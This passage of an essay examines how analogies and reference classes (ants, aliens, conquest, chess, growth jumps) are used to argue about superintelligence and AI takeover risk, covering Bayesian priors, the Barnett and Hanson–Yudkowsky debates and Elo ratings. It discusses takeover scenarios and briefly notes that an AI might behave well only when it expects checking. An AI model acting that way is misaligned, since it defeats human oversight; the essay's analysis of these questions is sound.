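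How probable a hypothesis becomes after new evidence depends on its prior probability. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. That result would raise a hypothesis from 10% to about 53%, but it would raise one at 0.01% to only about 0.1%, and most people would go on ignoring it. An analogy that raises a hypothesis from 0.01% to 10% is therefore useful, even though the hypothesis is still improbable.

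Salmon also drew on the philosopher Abner Shimony, who argued that hypotheses from serious scientists deserve more than a negligible prior because some have succeeded. But the right answer has often been one that nobody had yet thought of, so Shimony advised giving each proposed hypothesis a fairly low prior and reserving much of the probability for the "catchall", the hypothesis that all the proposals are wrong. By this advice, someone who finds the ant, alien and conquest comparisons all worth considering should still give a good deal of weight to futures that resemble none of them.

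Nobody can derive an exact prior probability from an analogy, and Salmon was content with rough ones. He usually argued that evidence "washes out" the priors. People who begin with different estimates will end up close together if they see enough data and agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that this convergence often fails at the frontier of research, so conclusions remain sensitive to the priors. Superintelligence is an extreme case because nobody has observed one. Studies of present AI systems may partly make up for this, but people disagree about how much we can learn from them about superintelligence. A prior taken from an analogy may therefore stay almost unchanged. This gives the analogy more influence than it would have in pharmacology, where clinical trials soon test such guesses.

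### Facts that everyone already knows

Bayes's theorem also creates a difficulty for the evidential use. On the usual Bayesian definition, *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* if

P(*H* | *E* and *K*) > P(*H* | *K*),

where *K* is everything we already know. The facts behind an analogy usually belong to *K*. Everyone who hears Hawking's example already knew that people build dams and that ants drown. Adding those facts to *K* changes nothing, so the two probabilities are equal and the analogy confirms nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

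A rule that raised our confidence because of an analogy, without new evidence, would face an objection that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made in 1989 to every rule of this kind. Someone who follows such a rule will accept as fair a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, known as a Dutch book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways around the difficulty. Salmon uses analogies to set the prior of a new hypothesis before applying Bayes's theorem. This avoids the objection but covers only new hypotheses, and the idea that machines might take over is not new. A more liberal approach allows people to revise their priors whenever they have a good argument for doing so, without following a rule. Archaeologists often do this when an analogy makes them see old finds differently. The approach describes how sensible people behave but gives no guidance, so two readers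 of the same history could revise their priors in opposite directions and both be justified under this approach. The third way is to get new evidence by experimenting on the source of the analogy.

The old-evidence problem is also less serious for real people than for the theory's ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion from every known fact. Someone who first learns from Kokotajlo how few soldiers Pizarro had can treat the number as ordinary evidence about how small a successful force can be. Someone who knew the number but had never connected it with AI corrects an oversight by making the connection. It seems reasonable for either of them to change their mind. Hearing the same comparison again should have no further effect, because they have already learned the fact or made the connection.

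### Experiments on a stand-in

The most ambitious claim for analogies as evidence comes from the physics of black holes. Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off thermal radiation, though far too weak to detect against the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 the physicist William Unruh noticed that the equations for sound in a moving fluid can take the same form as those in Hawking's calculation. If water drained from a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from a loudspeaker below the plughole could not escape, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, in the sense of mute. If the analogy holds, a dumb hole should emit similar radiation in the form of sound. In 2016 the physicist Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of it in a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter that behaves like a fluid.

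Does this tell us anything about black holes? Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that it can. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A certain model describes the laboratory system well enough under the relevant conditions.
2. Another model describes the target well enough under the relevant conditions.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
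4. We cannot observe the target's behaviour directly.
5. We can observe the effect in the laboratory system.

Concluding from a fluid experiment that black holes also emit Hawking radiation requires extra support, because Hawking's calculation relies on waves so short that the theory behind it should no longer apply to them. The answer is an argument from universality, according to which the effect does not depend on what happens at very small scales. Finding the radiation in several quite different fluids would support that argument.

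*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) puts in Bayesian form the argument that experiments on fluids can support the claim that black holes radiate. The link between source and target is an assumption *X* that bears on both, such as the assumption that small-scale physics makes no difference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *X* has a probability of 50%. If *X* is true, a given fluid will show the radiation with a probability of 90%, and black holes will with a probability of 80%. If *X* is false, the figures are 30% and 10%. Before any experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is 45%. A success in one fluid raises the probability of *X* to 75%, and with it that of black hole radiation to about 63%. Successes in a second and a third kind of fluid raise the probability of black hole radiation to 73% and then about 78%.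 Further successes cannot raise it above 80%, its value when *X* is certain.

The paper proves that this levelling off is a general feature, so even a very large range of laboratory systems would not settle the matter. It also proves that an experiment teaches us more about the target when we are less sure of the source's fundamental physics, so superfluid helium-3 would be more informative than a Bose–Einstein condensate, which physicists understand better. The old-evidence problem does not arise, because the experiments produce new observations.

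*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) argues that the second step begs the question. Black holes are inaccessible, so nobody knows that the model applies to them. If it does, Hawking's radiation follows, and if it does not, the behaviour of a fluid is irrelevant. In the example above, the 80% figure already expresses confidence that black holes fit the model, which no experiment on a fluid can supply. At most, the paper argues, the experiments could show that if black holes radiate, the small-scale physics can be left out of the description.

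Supporters can point out that every experiment needs an argument that the thing in the laboratory stands in for the thing outside it. Physicists have measured how well iron conducts heat at the pressure and temperature of a planet's core, though nobody has sampled a core. Such experiments differ in how much we know independently about the target. According to *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026), results from laboratory fluids carry over to the expanding universe because the theory of that target is well tested, whereas the theory of black holes is what is in doubt. Crowther and colleagues consider even the cosmological tests indirect, because those tests depend on disputed assumptions about the early universe. Nappo and Cangiotti take a middle position in *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022). They treat a dumb hole as the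 source of an ordinary analogy, like Galileo's comparison of the moon with the Earth, and calculate that it gives limited confirmation. Bartha also writes in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (2022) that observations of a source can support a conclusion about a target to varying degrees.

For superintelligence, the second step is harder still. Researchers can stage any number of games between a chess engine and a weaker player, and each result is new evidence about chess. It bears on superintelligence only if a conflict between an AI system and humanity would work like such a contest, which is what the two sides disagree about. Black hole physicists can rely on relativity and quantum theory, which have each passed many tests, but nobody has a comparable theory of how very capable agents behave. On the other hand, physicists will still be unable to experiment on black holes, while AI developers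 keep building systems closer to superintelligence than the last. Experiments on those systems are more like testing a drug on animals, where researchers start from known similarities between the animals and humans.

### Barnett's case against arguing from analogies

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, made the opposite case in January 2024. He had collected ten comparisons from the debate about AI risk, among them Russell's remark about an alien species, Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons and Wiener's with the sorcerer's apprentice. He accepted some uses of them but complained that people constantly mistake them for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. He thought they establish almost nothing important about how real AI systems work, yet leave the audience with the impression that somebody has a specific and credible model.

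Barnett distinguished three purposes that an analogy can serve:

1. It can explain a new concept to someone.
2. It can evoke a picture of something in the listener's mind.
3. It can serve as a member of a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the present one. Such a set can give a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in it, or provide the basis of some other model.

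The first two are illustrative uses, and Barnett thinks such analogies are generally bad arguments, though they may be good explanations. He considers the third legitimate in principle but weak in practice. Doing it properly would require searching for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke an image the speaker doesn't want, and then working out a base rate. People usually offer one case, and he suspects they choose it for the image. He asks, for example, why a speaker should compare AI to a young chimpanzee and not to a golden retriever.

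Barnett accepts that a single analogy can show that something is possible. One of his ten examples compares training an AI system with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people do not make that their goal. Barnett grants that a process that selects for one thing can therefore produce a mind that wants another. To show that this is likely in AI, he says, one would have to explain why evolution is a better comparison than the learning that a person does within one lifetime. He also cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who objects that the evolution argument treats modern humans as a system trained in one environment and then used in another. Each person learns throughout life, so ancient and modern humans are more like two systems with the same design and different training. This objection concerns how the two processes work, and Barnett calls for detailed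 "object-level" arguments of this kind about AI itself in place of comparisons.

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a June 2023 post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, raises a similar worry and gives an example of a metaphor that led to a wrong expectation. The author considers human learning a better metaphor for modern AI than statistics. Children learn best when easy material comes before hard material, so the metaphor suggests that ordering training data this way should greatly help AI systems, but the author had yet to see a convincing demonstration that it does. The post also discusses the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probability. This is literally true of their training. Measured by how well it predicted text, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters was only slightly better than the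 one with 13 billion, giving the correct next piece of text a probability of about 18% instead of 14%. But the larger version scored 94% on three-digit subtraction and the smaller one 9%, which someone who took the parrot as a model of these systems' abilities would not have expected. The post concludes that we can usually say only that one aspect of AI is like something else.

### Replies to Barnett

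One reply to Barnett's essay was that forecasters cannot avoid comparison, because the systems in question do not exist yet. Barnett offered his own picture of AI systems growing up inside human society, and called it a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. But an extrapolation, like an analogy, has a source and a target. Here the source is the AI systems of 2024, and the conclusion is that the target, the systems of some later year, will resemble them in certain respects. The critics added that calling both "AI" does not make them similar. Informed people dispute the hypothesis that dangerous future systems would resemble today's language models.

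This reply is right that an extrapolation needs the same scrutiny as an analogy, but the two are not equally well grounded. Anyone can examine and measure present systems and watch how they change from one generation to the next, and developers may well build their successors by similar methods. Hardly any of this is true of aliens. However, Barnett's critics observed that an analogy with aliens is unlikely to make anyone confident in a detailed prediction, since we know nothing about aliens. An analogy with today's systems supports more specific expectations, for example that training methods that are reasonably safe now will remain so, and people may hold these expectations too firmly because the comparison feels natural.

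Object-level argument also probably cannot replace comparison altogether. If we could state exactly which features produce an outcome and how, we could argue from those features without the source case. We often know less than this. Bob, for example, needed Sue's offer to price his car. Similarly, someone might work out which factors decide whether a small group can take over a large one and still need past cases to learn which combinations of those factors succeed.

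Another defence of analogies is that they quickly reveal where people disagree. In the interview that Barnett took the chimpanzee example from, the researcher Ajeya Cotra considered the rival view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. She answered that engineers decided what Google Maps should do and then wrote code to make it do that, and that nobody produces modern AI systems this way. The two comparisons quickly raised the question of how far developers' intentions fix a system's behaviour, though neither answers it. Barnett regards the Google Maps view as a caricature of what informed optimists believe. If he is right, the exchange did not show where Cotra disagrees with them.

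The most fundamental reply to Barnett is that an analogy should be judged only by the point it is meant to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that a field can't be tied in a knot. Future AI will resemble aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and not in others, so on this view it makes no sense to ask which it resembles most overall. We can only ask whether it shares the feature the speaker has in mind. Walliser and colleagues likewise claim that things are similar only in some respect.

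Barnett accepted that an analogy may help or mislead depending on the point being made, but he did not think listeners limit the analogy to that point. He said the word "alien" makes him think of a creature with no shared history or concepts, and also of a film monster bent on extermination. A speaker may intend only the first meaning and convey the second as well. Judging an analogy by its intended point seems correct as a standard for arguments, and the four questions in the previous section follow it. But an argument can be sound as the speaker means it and still leave the audience with a false belief.

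### Whether comparisons change people's minds

Researchers can test how much listeners absorb beyond an analogy's intended point. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from people in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific, and kept the 815 that passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles.

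Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations, two of language models and two of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each technology, one packet described the systems in human terms and the other did not. For example, one said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which 97 of the 815 read, consisted of unedited excerpts that warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

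The human terms made little or no difference. The researchers measured their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. When they combined the two technologies, twelve of their thirteen measures favoured no effect, and the thirteenth, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The packet of warnings did change some views. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 in favour of a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and about 37 in favour of a loss of confidence in safety testing. Even the warnings produced no clear result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the debate about superintelligence.

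The study is some evidence against the fear that a few loaded words will give readers a false picture, but it bears only indirectly on the four comparisons. A reader may hardly notice a passing use of the word "think", whereas the anthill is the whole content of Hawking's example. The study also covered a single sitting, and the researchers note that repeated exposure might have larger effects.

The result for the warnings is hard to interpret. That analysis had no control group that read something else, and the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain part of the shift in those answers. The packet also mixed arguments with comparisons, including a statement that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, so we can't tell which of them changed people's views. Finding out would require giving several groups the same argument, with a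 comparison to ants for one group, a comparison to aliens for another and no comparison for a third.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the public's own metaphors for AI on a large scale, on the theory that they reveal attitudes people find hard to put into words. If so, people's beliefs may shape their metaphors as well as the other way around, and someone who calls AI an alien may already have been afraid of it.

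## Rival analogies and the choice of reference class

Choosing a different analogy can lead to the opposite conclusion. Barnett's example was the chimpanzee and the golden retriever. In the interview he drew on, Cotra repeated a comparison from an art podcast between developing AI and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee at home. The animal may be charming and its owners may do all they can to guide it, but once grown it could tear their faces off. People also raise golden retrievers from infancy, and the dogs seldom hurt them.

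One critic answered that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of the species on Earth. The critic then allowed that people may usually succeed, though slowly, with the species they try to domesticate. The success rate therefore depends on whether one divides by all species or only by those people have tried to domesticate. Barnett replied that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for their character, whereas developers train AI systems by selecting for good behaviour. He thought one could find reasons against either analogy.

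The four questions for judging an analogy are more useful here than trading reasons. A golden retriever is gentle because breeders kept the gentle dogs for many generations. A home-raised chimpanzee is dangerous because a good upbringing does not remove what it inherited from its wild ancestors. The choice between the two analogies therefore depends on whether training an AI system is more like breeding or upbringing. A defender of Cotra read her this way, as warning people who think that treating AI systems well is enough to make them moral. If training is more like breeding, the golden retriever is the better source, though breeders can select only for behaviour they see, and an AI system might behave well only when it expects somebody to check.

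People have compared AI to much more than two animals. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or its side effects. They include a brain, an alien, a trick, autocomplete on steroids, a tool, a slave, a judge, a weapon, the new electricity and a pollutant. Maas does not claim that the list is complete, and it omits comparisons to chess engines, anthills and conquistadors.

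Lawyers call the resulting disputes "battles of analogies". Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as collage tools that combine stored copies of their training pictures. Others answered that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The companies probably infringed copyright if the collage comparison is right, but training may be fair use or fall outside copyright law altogether if the inspector comparison is right. The two sides here can at least investigate how much of the pictures a model retains, which is what they disagree about.

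A metaphor can be wrong when a forecaster uses it, because it can lead to a false prediction, as it did for the person who inferred that whales have gills. Maas's view that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, may hold for a lawmaker who needs a category for a new technology.

### Three classes for the intelligence explosion

Forecasters have a more statistical version of the same dispute, starting from a reference class instead of a single source. People have proposed several reference classes for the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI systems able to improve AI would set off a very rapid rise in ability. In January 2010, a writer called taw on the forum LessWrong placed the hypothesis among beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and wrote that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0%.

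Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses a reference class in which enormous changes do occur. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), he described history as long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps to a much faster rate. The table gives the figures Yudkowsky later quoted from him and the speed-ups calculated from them.

| What grew | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up |
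|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 550 million years ago | 34 million years | |
| Population of hunters | about 2 million years ago | 230,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Population of farmers | about 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270-fold |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years, later 15 | about 60-fold |

Hanson reasoned that if another jump resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double every week to every month, though dividing 15 years by his factors of 60 and 250 gives three weeks to three months. The date is less clear. Output or population doubled seven to ten times in each of the hunting, farming and industrial eras, which would make the next jump overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, which would put the jump around 2075.

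*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) also uses the reference class to predict who would gain. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a lot relative to outsiders. As people share information more easily and depend on each other over larger areas, pioneers find it harder to displace everyone else. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

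Yudkowsky showed how easily one can add to the list. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) puts self-improving AI in a class of huge changes in how the world produces complex designs, along with the origin of life and the point at which humans, and not only evolution, began to design things. Judging by that class, anyone who predicts more of the same will look absurdly overconservative. Yudkowsky did not mean this as a serious forecast. He wrote that whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right class and not the others, so the resemblance is no help beforehand.

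The two classes answer slightly different questions. The members of taw's class are predictions, so their success rate bears on how far to trust someone who predicts a new world. Hanson's are past events, which bear on what a transformation would be like if it came. One could accept both, and think that such predictions are unreliable but that the world occasionally changes enormously. Both classes also have faults. Readers objected to taw's 0% success rate, arguing that some industrialists had correctly believed they were ending an old order. Hanson's class has only four members, and the thing that grows changes from brains to people to economic output.

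If a prophecy of doom had come true in full, nobody would be left to record it. In the discussion of the post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), taw answered that this matters only for all-or-nothing disasters. Most prophets of doom foretold wars, famines or shortages, which come in degrees, and we would have noticed many smaller disasters.

Hanson has used more than one reference class. According to AI Impacts, he has said that, from an outside view, the current AI boom does not seem different from earlier ones. Those booms faded, so this class suggests a much less dramatic near future than the growth jumps do. The current boom has since gone far beyond its predecessors, which suggests that they were a poor guide, though one exception can't prove it.

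### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

Probability theory cannot answer this from the two figures. Imagine that 1,000 Englishmen have lived in Madeira, to the benefit of 100, and that 1,000 people with tuberculosis have lived there, to the benefit of 900. Ten people are on both lists. Madeira may have helped all ten or harmed all ten, and neither total would change. In symbols, we have

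P(benefit | English) = 0.1 and P(benefit | tuberculosis) = 0.9,

but P(benefit | English and tuberculosis) could be anything from 0 to 1. Both figures are correct, and together they tell us nothing about someone with John Smith's combination of features.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this difficulty in 1949 as the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. These criteria conflict, because a narrower class usually has fewer members and so less reliable statistics. A commenter on taw's 2009 post similarly suggested taking the overlap of the rival classes. That overlap has ten members for John Smith, but no cases belong to both "jumps in the growth rate" and "machines taking over research".

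In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that nearly every account of probability has this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Anyone who thinks that evidence supports one probability over another has to say which facts about the case to take into account. The only accounts that escape the problem place so few limits on degrees of belief that they give no guidance. Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as relative to a condition, so that "the probability that John Smith will benefit" is incomplete until someone states the condition. This removes the contradiction between the two figures, but John Smith still has to choose which one to use when deciding whether to go.

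A reader of taw's post gave a more everyday example. Someone who meets a bear can class it with land mammals, most of which are harmless, or with carnivores, most of which are dangerous. taw replied that the vast majority of carnivores are probably tiny creatures such as insects, so that class is even safer, but that animals bigger than oneself tend to be dangerous. We don't need to settle this for bears, because we know what they do to people. The choice of class matters most when we know little about the thing itself, as with superintelligence.

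### The case for the outside view

Despite this problem, forecasts from reference classes often work well. In the late 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go according to plan even when similar projects have usually overrun. Kahneman's favourite example was his own team, which was writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. Its members thought they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a member who knew the record of similar teams, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. His own team took eight years.

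The members' first estimate was an inside view, based on their plan and their progress so far. The record of the other teams gave an outside view. Experiments have also found that inside views tend to be too optimistic. In one study, people who described in detail when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar tasks in the past, they correctly said they usually finished one day before.

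The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a method for large building projects. Without needing to know what will go wrong, the planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their final costs compared with their budgets, and places the new project in that distribution. According to guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, the budget for a new railway needed about 40% extra to have an even chance of being enough, and 57% extra to have a four-in-five chance.

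Hanson thinks people should forecast technology in the same spirit. He opened *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), an October 2005 mailing-list discussion, with Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo's claim that the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" when people use both methods with equal skill. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that leads to an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. In his 2008 post, he warned that people keep preferring the inside view after they learn that it does worse, partly because it lets them show off what they know. They justify this by finding reasons why the present case is an exception. He recalled the claim that the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy, and told readers to expect similar excuses about the next jump in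 growth.

The warning is useful because the excuses sound plausible. Each of the teams that spent seven years on a curriculum could presumably have explained why it would be faster than the others. But sometimes the present case really is an exception, and the warning does not help us recognise when it is.

### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that nobody has an outside view of when AI will arrive, because an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution. An analogy with a few past events doesn't qualify, and people tend to pick the events after deciding on the conclusion. Hanson had suggested that, for events that seem to have no precedent, one could count how often past predictions of unprecedented events came true. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson must have had a good idea of the result when he thought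 of this class, and asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that nobody keeps a list of the members, so a person collecting them would mostly remember those that suited their thesis.

Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such strict condition. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when information about similar cases is available, and that deliberately ignoring what is special about a case can feel irresponsible. Hanson admitted that leaving things out can bias any analysis, but he thought inside views fail so often that a rough outside view will usually do better.

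Commenting on taw's November 2009 post, Yudkowsky objected that many disputes end in "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. He recommended looking at how the thing itself works and reasoning about causes.

Yudkowsky makes his case most fully in the 2010 post. He imagines a file of well over a hundred predictions by students about when they would finish their homework. In nearly all of them, the student expected to finish about nine days before the deadline and finished one or two days before. A new student's last three assignments followed the same pattern. We don't know everything that delays students, but we have good reason to think that the same causes are at work each time, so we predict that this student will finish a day before the deadline and ignore any claim that this time will be different. This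 is like drawing another ball from a barrel after many draws. Yudkowsky thinks an outside view requires many past cases, a new case that is no more unlike them than they are unlike each other, and similar forces operating in all of them. He thinks that self-improving AI is far from meeting these conditions, and that evidence about homework cannot justify ignoring arguments about how such a system would work.

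Almost any new case can meet the part of the condition about unlikeness if the members of the class differ enough from each other. The evolution of animal brains is so different from the Industrial Revolution that an economy run by AI may differ no more from either than they do from each other. The other parts of the condition count more strongly against Hanson's class. It has four members instead of hundreds, Hanson included them because growth sped up each time, and nobody has shown that similar forces caused the speedups.

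Measuring how unlike two cases are also brings back the reference class problem, since cases are alike or unlike only in some respect. Another forecaster later made a related point about Christmas shopping: even grouping this year with the last ten is a judgement, and one could ask why ten years and not every year since childhood. That judgement is far easier than any about AI, but it is the same kind of judgement.

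The long-term record of outside views is also disputed. Yudkowsky argued in early 2010 that with a hundred possible reference classes to choose from, picking one for a forecast 20 years ahead amounts to assuming the conclusion. One reader replied that when people feared running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, anyone who had ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have rightly predicted growth of 2–3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected that the reader had picked these cases because they turned out like the past, and asked how well the method would have done on nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the Internet. The reader answered that none of those had changed the long-run trends. Neither had a fair sample of cases. In a comment on taw's 2009 post, Hanson had already suggested collecting many past disputes, recording which kind of reasoning each side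 used, and counting who turned out to be right.

### Hanson's reply

In the comments on the 2010 post, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion. He said he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and had written much more about them than a single projection from past growth. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but he objected to the suggestion that anyone who kept arguing about details was showing off.

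More importantly, Hanson argued that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Both rely on abstractions, and should be judged by how well grounded those abstractions are. An outside view uses surface features that have proved useful, such as growth rates. An inside view uses ideas about how things work internally and links them in longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to look at the track record of people who had reasoned with abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improving", and to explain what those words leave out. In an exchange two years earlier, he had also denied that comparisons suddenly become useless once two things differ enough, because a comparison only needs some useful abstraction that covers both.

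Norton would ask for a fact that covers both cases, and Hanson in effect claims that there are such facts about economic growth. Yudkowsky responded by removing the labels, listing the bare events, and asking how much we can learn from them about the future one. He thought that the invention of agriculture, described this way, teaches us little about self-improving AI. His objection seems right about the speed of the next jump, where Hanson has only a pattern in a few numbers. It applies less clearly to Hanson's claim about who gains, because Hanson gives a reason for that claim: producers increasingly depend on each other. We can ask whether this is true of an AI developer.

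They also disagreed about aliens. Hanson said the obvious outside view of future contact with them is based on past contact between societies. Yudkowsky asked why one should not instead plot how contacts have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the line to extremely peaceful aliens. The same history thus supports fear or reassurance, depending on whether one averages past contacts or extends the trend.

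### Dropping the term

Kokotajlo, who wrote the post on conquest, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". He had once been enthusiastic about the outside view, but found that people now applied the name to very different things, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for one's own bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model for forecasting AI appeared on both his outside-view and his inside-view lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. As an example of a use that doesn't, *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, leaves some room for the "Outside View argument" that certain smart people disagree with him.

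Kokotajlo had nothing against the methods themselves, but he objected that their shared name gives them all the prestige of experiments that tested only one of them. He wanted people to say "reference class", "trend" or "deference" instead, so that listeners could ask which class and why. He listed analogy separately, as something like a reference class with lower standards, where the cases may be few and the similarities weak. His own argument from three conquests fits that definition of analogy.

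Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. He predicted that people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting", since the appeal is being able to pick the class that gives the answer they want. Another commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and worried that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases. People can still choose a class dishonestly under the new terms, but it is harder for them to avoid saying which class they used than to avoid saying whether they took the outside view.

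### Whether Yudkowsky's own analogies meet his condition

Yudkowsky often uses analogies himself, including the one with Stockfish. If he offered these as reference classes, they would fail his own condition, because a superintelligence in conflict with humanity differs from a chess program far more than chess programs differ from each other. His comparisons also do not come from a search through all the relevant cases, which Barnett asks of anyone who argues from a reference class.

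The best defence is that the condition applies only to someone who reads a probability off past cases. A possibility proof needs only one case, and an illustration can use an imaginary one. An analogy can also show a mechanism at work in a simple setting, as the Stockfish example does for skill, but the speaker must then argue separately that the mechanism operates elsewhere. Yudkowsky has described his own practice in roughly this way. In 2008 he said that he compared self-improving AI with the first replicating molecules only as an illustration, and that nothing quantitative followed from the comparison. The 2010 post says that he would mostly prefer causal reasoning that leads to "weak, vague predictions". He calls this approach *the weak inside view*, and in discussing it he contrasted his prediction of "a qualitative speedup" with Hanson's extension of a graph.

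The defence works as long as the predictions stay weak. But it is a strong claim that one can easily foresee a smarter system reaching its goals, and the causal argument would have to support that claim without relying on Stockfish's many wins. Hanson's question about track records then applies to Yudkowsky, because reasoning from "intelligence" to what a superintelligence will achieve also lacks a long record of success.

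His opponent Hanson could use the same defence and say that farming and industry only illustrate how gains spread through trade. The argument would then be about whether an AI developer will depend on its trading partners as much as eighteenth-century Britain did. taw could not use this defence, because a success rate of 0% is a frequency and does not illustrate a mechanism.

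## The chess analogy and whether skill overcomes resources

People draw two arguments from chess, one about resources and one about prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares make the second in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that we can foresee Stockfish's win without foreseeing its moves. They point out that an amateur's belief about the result doesn't come only from guessing each move. If an amateur imagines a game and always gives Stockfish the move that looks best to the amateur, the imaginary Stockfish plays at the amateur's level and wins about half the time. The amateur still bets on the real Stockfish, knowing that it will find moves the amateur would have missed.

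The other argument comes from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. According to the blogger titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

The first argument could be right even if the second is wrong. If Stockfish started with only its king, its moves would be just as hard to predict, but we could predict that it would not win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. To predict who will win, we need to know what each side starts with as well as who plays better.

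### What a rating predicts

Our confidence that Stockfish beats amateurs comes from records of past games. Chess organisations summarise such records with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which gives every player a number. If your opponent's rating is *D* points higher than yours, your expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Players with equal ratings expect half a point each per game, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. titotal estimates their own strength at about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish 14's at 3549. Dividing the 2,449-point gap by 400 gives 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million, so the formula gives titotal about one point in 1.3 million games. Against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853, it gives titotal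 about one point in 24,000 games.

Nobody has played enough games to check figures this small. titotal suspects that the true chance of beating Stockfish is even lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code. More importantly, the formula covers only games that start from the usual position, and a rating is a summary of results. We can't rate a superintelligence's ability to win a conflict with humanity, because there are no earlier conflicts to calculate from. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need some other reason to expect it to reach its goals.

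### An amateur with an extra queen

In chess, a stronger player can make an unequal game more interesting by starting without some pieces, which is called giving odds. titotal played games in which the chess engine Stockfish gave odds, using the highest level on the chess site Lichess.

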